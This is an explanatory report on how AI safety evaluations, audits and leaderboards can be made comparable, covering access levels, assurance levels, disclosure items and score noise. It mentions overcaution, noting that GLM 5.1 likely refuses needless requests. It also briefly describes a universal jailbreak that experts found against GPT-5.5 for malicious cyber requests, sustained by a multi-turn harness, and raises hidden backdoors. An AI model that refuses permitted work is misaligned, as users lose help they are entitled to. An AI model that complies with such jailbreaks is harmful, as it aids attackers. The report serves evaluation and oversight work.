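OpenAI's May 2026 playbook recommends a set-up for each of three kinds of claim: strong elicitation of a capability, controlled comparison, and the strength of safeguards.

| Claim | Recommended set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do a certain task | The strongest tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The set-up, the cost, and why it represents the claimed ability |
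| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand a certain attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the method of attack, and the attacker's budget |
| Comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with harnesses chosen in advance | The shared set-up and its known limits |

CAISI's hacking scores come from something close to a controlled comparison. Its jailbreak tests used attacks that were already public, so they are much better evidence about amateurs who copy jailbreaks from the internet than about experts. When AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5, they found one jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the attack going over many turns.

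OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous. If an attempt costs $10 and works 2 per cent of the time, an attacker can expect to pay $500 per success. Two models with the same success rate could pose quite different risks if one costs ten times as much to run.

OpenAI has an interest in these rules because evaluators will apply them to its own products. It suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, which could favour models that OpenAI trained to work with it. It also warns that giving attackers too large a budget could exaggerate a danger. But much of the advice runs against its commercial interest, because stronger testing tends to reveal more of a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also says it has given METR and Apollo Research access to reasoning traces since GPT-5.

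The scheme does not cover tests like the 2025 exercise. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. A harness that helps a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves, so it is hard to define the strongest set-up for these tests.

### What the EU Code means by appropriate access

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what kind. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that they believe match three standards in the Code.

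| Level | Access to the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, raw reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | The above, plus fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' verdicts | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | The above, plus activations, gradients, all logits and full access to the filters | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

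Each level also includes information about the model. At AL1, the developer discloses the system prompt, the topics it excluded from the training data, and details of its safeguards. An AL3 auditor would also receive full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large gains in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

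Charnock and colleagues base their access levels on several parts of the Code. Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, gives outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators need the same access for a full risk assessment. An appendix treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and covers past test results and training data where they are relevant to the risk. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

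The link between the levels and the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. Meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply. The standards also refer to industry practice, so they could shift if developers became more restrictive. The researchers count log-probabilities as state of the art partly because companies have offered them before, but the leading closed models no longer return them to ordinary customers.

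Even full compliance with the rules on access would not make audits comparable. If one developer gives its evaluators AL1 access and another gives AL2, each level may be appropriate to the risks of that developer's models. But the evaluators with AL2 access could still find faults that those with AL1 would miss.

Government bodies are also developing guidance. NIST reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluators. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring *uplift*, the extra ability people gain by using AI.

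### How much assurance an audit gives

Access levels describe what an auditor may use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. The audits it describes examine a whole company, including its security, computing hardware and decision-making.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
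|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Text, reasoning and logits from several versions; some internal information | Achievable now |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box access, safety documents and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any part of the company | Possibly early 2027 |
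| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

At the two lower levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to detect deliberate deception. AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those at the forefront. Their estimates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting soon.

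The labels AL1 and AAL-1 are easy to confuse. Both schemes appeared in January 2026, and two researchers worked on both. AAL-1 includes logits, while AL1 includes neither logits nor log-probabilities, so of the two, only AAL-1 allows likelihood scoring. If a report lists only "level 1 access", readers cannot tell which scoring methods were possible.

A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe, because an AAL-3 audit could show with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. An AAL-1 audit of a worse developer might find nothing obvious. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, which may fix problems before publication. Two reports may therefore each list three faults even though one company had already fixed ten others.

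Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change a system's risks by adding a tool or relaxing a filter, without changing the model. They want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Without this check, a fair comparison between two test versions may not apply to the products on sale.

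### Whether every developer should give the same access

Equal access would remove the penalty for openness and also let one auditor apply the same methods to competing models. The main objection is security. Charnock and colleagues explain that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that an auditor who examines filters may learn how to defeat them. An auditor who works for several developers could also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. This is a particular problem for comparisons, which work best when one auditor examines every model.

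Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can reduce these risks with the kinds of protection that Casper and colleagues proposed, along with temporary accounts and audit trails. This is plausible because other industries already rely on such measures. But when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so there was little direct evidence that these measures would work for AI. Some of the tools that let auditors analyse a model without seeing its weights were also still too inefficient for large computations.

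Deeper access also takes time. Developers have to assign staff to supervise auditors, and a long evaluation may delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 business days, the auditors may finish testing a version that nobody will use. Access to log-probabilities can sometimes make up for a shorter audit, because auditors need fewer samples.

None of this justifies limiting every auditor to what the least open developer allows. Charnock and colleagues argue that one form of access cannot replace another. A hidden backdoor may be very hard to find by prompting, even for an auditor who has all the training data. If a developer lets auditors search its model's weights for backdoors, the search is useful to that model's users whether or not competitors allow the same.

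Comparing models at a common minimum level of access, and using deeper access wherever a developer permits it, would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. AL1 is a reasonable choice for that minimum. With it, Souly and colleagues could have seen GPT-5's reasoning, and independent testers could have switched off the filters on Claude Fable 5. An auditor could also test American models with and without filters to separate the effect of the filters from that of the safety training. None of this requires access to the weights. AL1 would not have prevented the grading errors in OpenAI's jailbreak test, because they were unrelated to access.

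### What a comparable report has to disclose

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the test's content, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's behaviour, and the validity checks. These details help readers compare models only if the report gives them separately for each model. CAISI's account of its safeguards does this well, but a single figure for all "U.S. reference models" does not separate the models.

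| Item | What to state for each model |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the score describes an ability, a safeguard, a tendency to misbehave or a difference between systems |
| System | Exact version, test dates, filters on or off in each test, and any fallback to another model |
| Access | What the auditor could see and change, and what the developer refused or could not provide |
| Settings | Prompt, harness, tools, reasoning level and sampling settings |
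| Attempts | Number of requests, attempts per request, token budget and the rule for choosing the best attempt |
| Scorer | Judge model, full instructions, pass mark and error rates on that model's answers |
| Exclusions | Treatment of refusals, cheating and broken tasks, with the number of each |
| Review | Which answers people checked, and whether they checked every model's answers in the same way |
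| Uncertainty | Margin of error, and whether it includes the judge's mistakes |
| Independence | Who paid, who chose the tests, what the developer could remove and which faults it fixed before publication |

Almost none of this would help an attacker. An auditor can say that it used the best of 30 jailbreaks without printing any of them, and can state that a developer withheld the model's reasoning without revealing what it contained. If the test prompts are too dangerous to publish, the auditor can keep the models' answers and let another qualified group rescore them. OpenAI's readers only learned that a grader had treated Claude unfairly because someone went back and read the models' answers.

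## Public safety leaderboards

Most people see safety scores on leaderboards, not in audit reports. A leaderboard lists many models together, so readers can easily miss differences in how each was tested.

### How three rankings work

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Stanford leaderboard that averages scores from five tests and began with 24 models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* presents AILuminate, which grades models on how often they give unacceptable answers in 12 hazard categories. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ranks nine companies instead of individual models in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

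| | HELM Safety | AILuminate | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Bias, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, hostile conversations, needless refusals | Single messages from a malicious or vulnerable user | 37 indicators of company practice, four of them benchmarks |
| Same protocol for all | Same tests for open and closed models | Same hazards and grading, but systems set up as each provider advises | Same indicators, but only five companies answered the survey |
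| Grader | Average of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B; a program for the bias test | Several specialised AI models | Seven experts, each grading areas they know |
| Ties and uncertainty | Averages, with no margin of error in the announcement | Five grades, with a general warning of "significant uncertainty" | Scores to two decimal places; individual grades confidential |
| Filters | No separate label | Named beside the system or listed in a separate table | No single rule, because the evidence comes from many tests |

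HELM Safety comes closest to testing every model at the lowest shared level of access. It scores the text that models write, so evaluators do not need log-probabilities. According to AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, the leaderboard now covers 81 models and runs them without a system prompt. Omitting the system prompt removes the developer's hidden instructions, but any filters on the developer's servers remain.

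Kaiyom and colleagues chose their judges partly because other models refused to grade some answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8 per cent of one weak model's answers to a jailbreak test. If a judge refuses to grade the most harmful answers, the least safe models will have the most missing grades.

The AI Safety Index relies mainly on public documents, so a company that discloses little may get a low grade even if its unpublished practices are good. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Audits usually have the opposite problem, because openness can expose more faults. Releasing a model's weights lowers a company's score on one of the index's indicators, because users can remove the safeguards, and raises it on another, because users can run the model privately.

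### Filters in the same table

In AILuminate's English results, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were both rated "Fair" through Mistral's API, and adding output moderation raised both ratings to "Good". All four results appear in one table alongside models with no added filter, such as Gemma 2 9b. The labels show which systems have added moderation, but readers may still compare a network alone with a filtered system because the ratings share a column.

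The MLCommons page of French results lists "AI Systems" and "Bare Models" in separate tables. It also names three models whose developers prohibited testing or asked for their results to be left out. Grok-3 is one of them, but the page doesn't say which reason applies to it.

The grades are relative to a reference based on two of the safest small open-weight models. A system is graded "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. If the reference gave unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of prompts, systems at 1.1 and 2.9 per cent would both be "Good", while one at 3.1 per cent would be "Fair". The official test has 12,000 prompts, so the 0.2-point difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance. Grades avoid false precision within each band but can exaggerate small differences at the boundary.

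The ratings also describe how models respond to ordinary requests, not jailbreak attempts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts. Attacks can also change how models rank. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on harmful requests with and without an automated attack. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth with the attack, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rose from sixth to third.

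### Three versions of MMLU

Equal access to a model does not guarantee comparable scores. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower there on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than Meta had reported. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2023) compared three implementations of MMLU and traced the gap to the software used to run the test.

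| Implementation | How it chose the answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | Most probable token of all, which had to be the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness, as the leaderboard used it | Most probable full answer | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA led the other model by 7.8 points on the original version of MMLU but trailed it by 3.9 on the leaderboard's version. Both models had open weights, so differences in access did not cause the reversal. EleutherAI, the research group behind the harness, changed its code to follow the original method, and Hugging Face reran the models. In 2024, the second version of the leaderboard replaced MMLU with a harder test.

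These changes made scores on that leaderboard consistent with one another, but did not standardise evaluation software elsewhere. In 2026, Li and colleagues compared three packages and still found differences of more than 20 points on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

### Four orders for the same models

The appendix to the AI Safety Index lists results from four sets of safety tests. Among them, AIR-Bench measures how often models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies, and TrustLLM covers qualities such as truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, runs a dashboard on which lower scores are better. Its six tests include measures of resistance to hijacking and willingness to lie under pressure.

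| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

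GLM 5.1 ranks first on AIR-Bench but sixth on HELM Safety, probably because it refuses too much. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, while HELM Safety includes XSTest, which penalises needless ones. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on XSTest, and no other model scored below 0.75.

The four measures still agree on some rankings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on all four, and Mistral Large is always last. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern among smaller models, whose ranks were stable at the top and bottom but unstable in the middle.

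Missing results also affect the averages. Qwen ranks fifth on the dashboard, but it has no score on one of the six CAIS tests, so its average covers only five. It would rank fourth if it had matched the best of the other models on the missing test, and seventh if it had matched the worst.

### Which places on HELM Safety hold up

Two earlier experiments give a rough scale for judging the gaps on HELM Safety. When Li and colleagues compared packages, one model's score on BBQ, the bias test, changed by 22.7 points. BBQ makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety average, so a change of that size would move the average by 4.5 points. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a typical standard deviation of 15.5 points when they swapped scorers. AI judges score the other four HELM Safety tests, so a shift of 15.5 points on each would move the average by 12.4 points.

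| Adjacent places | Gap in points | Above 4.5? | Above 12.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and GPT-5.5 | 1 | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini or Grok | 9 | Yes | No |
| Gemini and Grok | 0 | No | No |
| Gemini or Grok and GLM | 6 | Yes | No |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 1 | No | No |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 13 | Yes | Yes |

Only Mistral's last place passes both checks, and even that depends on BBQ. Mistral scored 0.14 on BBQ and Gemini scored 0.00, although guessing among the three options would give about 0.33. The program accepts only exact matches, so it most likely failed to match many of their answers to the options. Mistral's published average includes its 0.14, but Gemini's leaves out its zero. Including the zero would lower Gemini's average from 0.87 to 0.70 and move it from joint fourth to seventh.

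Excluding BBQ for every model gives Mistral a score of 0.81 and puts GLM last at 0.77. Grok rises to 0.94, 2 points behind Claude Opus 4.7. Adjacent models in the ranking are then at most 7 points apart.

Larger gaps still hold, with Qwen, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 leading both GLM and Mistral by at least 15 points whether or not BBQ is included. The yardstick may also be too strict for comparing models scored by the same judge. It comes from small models, some of them altered to stop them refusing, and a flagship model's score of 0.98 has less room to change. The yardstick is better suited to comparing a HELM Safety score with one from another leaderboard.

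The leading models' scores are also close together because the tests are becoming too easy. Qwen, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests. The Stanford catalogue classes that test and a second HELM Safety component, AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, as saturated. These two tests make up two-fifths of the average, so that share does little to separate the leading models.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

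Developers can also have unequal access to the leaderboard itself. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote, so it measures general preference rather than safety. It can still influence safety rankings. The Future of Life Institute used Arena's April 2026 leaderboard to help decide which companies to include in its index.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing one to release. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In their experiments, training on Arena data improved results on a related benchmark by up to 112 per cent in relative terms.

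Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will average about 20 points above the true value. Testing the chosen version again with fresh votes would remove this advantage. A developer that tests many versions would still have a better chance of finding one that voters really do prefer than a developer with only one attempt.

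The Arena's operators disputed the study, saying that private testing was open to all developers, that their policy was to publish a score only for the model a developer released, and that the 112 per cent gain came from a separate automated benchmark, not public votes. These replies weaken the claim that companies could publish their luckiest result, but they do not address the concern about unequal data.

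Developers' unequal access to leaderboards needs a different remedy from evaluators' unequal access to models. Giving evaluators log-probabilities would not have changed how many versions Meta could test, and evaluators would learn nothing new about a closed model if every developer were limited to one private test. AILuminate addresses developers' access to the test by offering 12,000 practice prompts and keeping another 12,000 private for the official test.

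### Groups instead of places

A leaderboard could show only the differences that its evidence supports. For HELM Safety, the table below separates two models only if their scores differ by at least 15 points both with and without BBQ.

| Protocol: five text-only tests, no system prompt, filters not stated, results from May 2026 | Models |
|---|---|
| Higher group | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6 Max Preview |
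| Not clearly separated from both groups | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 |
| Lower group | GLM 5.1, Mistral Large |
| No result | Meta's Muse Spark |

The models within each group are in alphabetical order. The 15-point threshold is a judgement. A leaderboard's maintainers would need to choose their own before seeing the results, preferably after rescoring a sample of answers with a second judge. Scores for each test would remain available, so readers could see that GLM's problem is mainly with XSTest.

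Results from a different protocol would go in a separate table, as in the French AILuminate results. A model tested with and without filters would appear once in each table. Scores based on log-probabilities for an open model and on written answers for a closed one would go in separate columns, even if both ran from 0 to 100. If enough anchor models had taken both tests, a converted score could appear beside the original with its margin of error.

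The AI Safety Index could also group companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank fifth and sixth, with scores of 0.88 and 0.87. If all seven experts graded a domain, one expert raising one grade from D to C would add 0.024 to a company's overall score, more than twice the gap between those two scores. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot calculate how much the experts disagreed.

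Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another. In the next edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the panel also gained a member and the index added two indicators. The new panel member and indicators may partly explain Meta's gain of 0.22 points and xAI's loss of 0.52, though they are unlikely to fully explain a loss as large as xAI's.

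### The case for a simple ranking

Placing companies in groups instead of ranking them has drawbacks. A ranking gives a company in fifth place an obvious reason to aim for fourth, and journalists can report it in one sentence. The Future of Life Institute says it makes companies' practices comparable in order to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its summary of the index lists ways each company could improve its next score with fairly modest effort.

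There is little evidence of how well this pressure works. Meta published a more detailed safety framework before it rose in the ranking, but new laws were also pushing companies to do so. The index reports that, over the same period, four leading companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. xAI had answered the institute's survey before but did not return it this time, and a low rank may lead some companies to stop cooperating rather than improve.

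A ranking also encourages developers to raise their scores with the least effort. If Mistral's low BBQ result comes from its answer format, fixing the format could raise that result from 0.14 to, say, 0.94. Its HELM Safety average would then rise from 0.67 to 0.83, enough to overtake GLM and DeepSeek, even though its answers would be no less biased. Training a model to refuse more requests could have a similar effect on its AIR-Bench score.

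Ranking models in groups keeps much of the incentive to improve, because companies still want to move up a group. Adding output moderation raised Mistral's models by a full AILuminate grade, which is a real improvement for customers who switch it on. Moving up a group takes a change larger than the noise in the scores, so a company gains nothing by closing a one-point gap with its neighbour.
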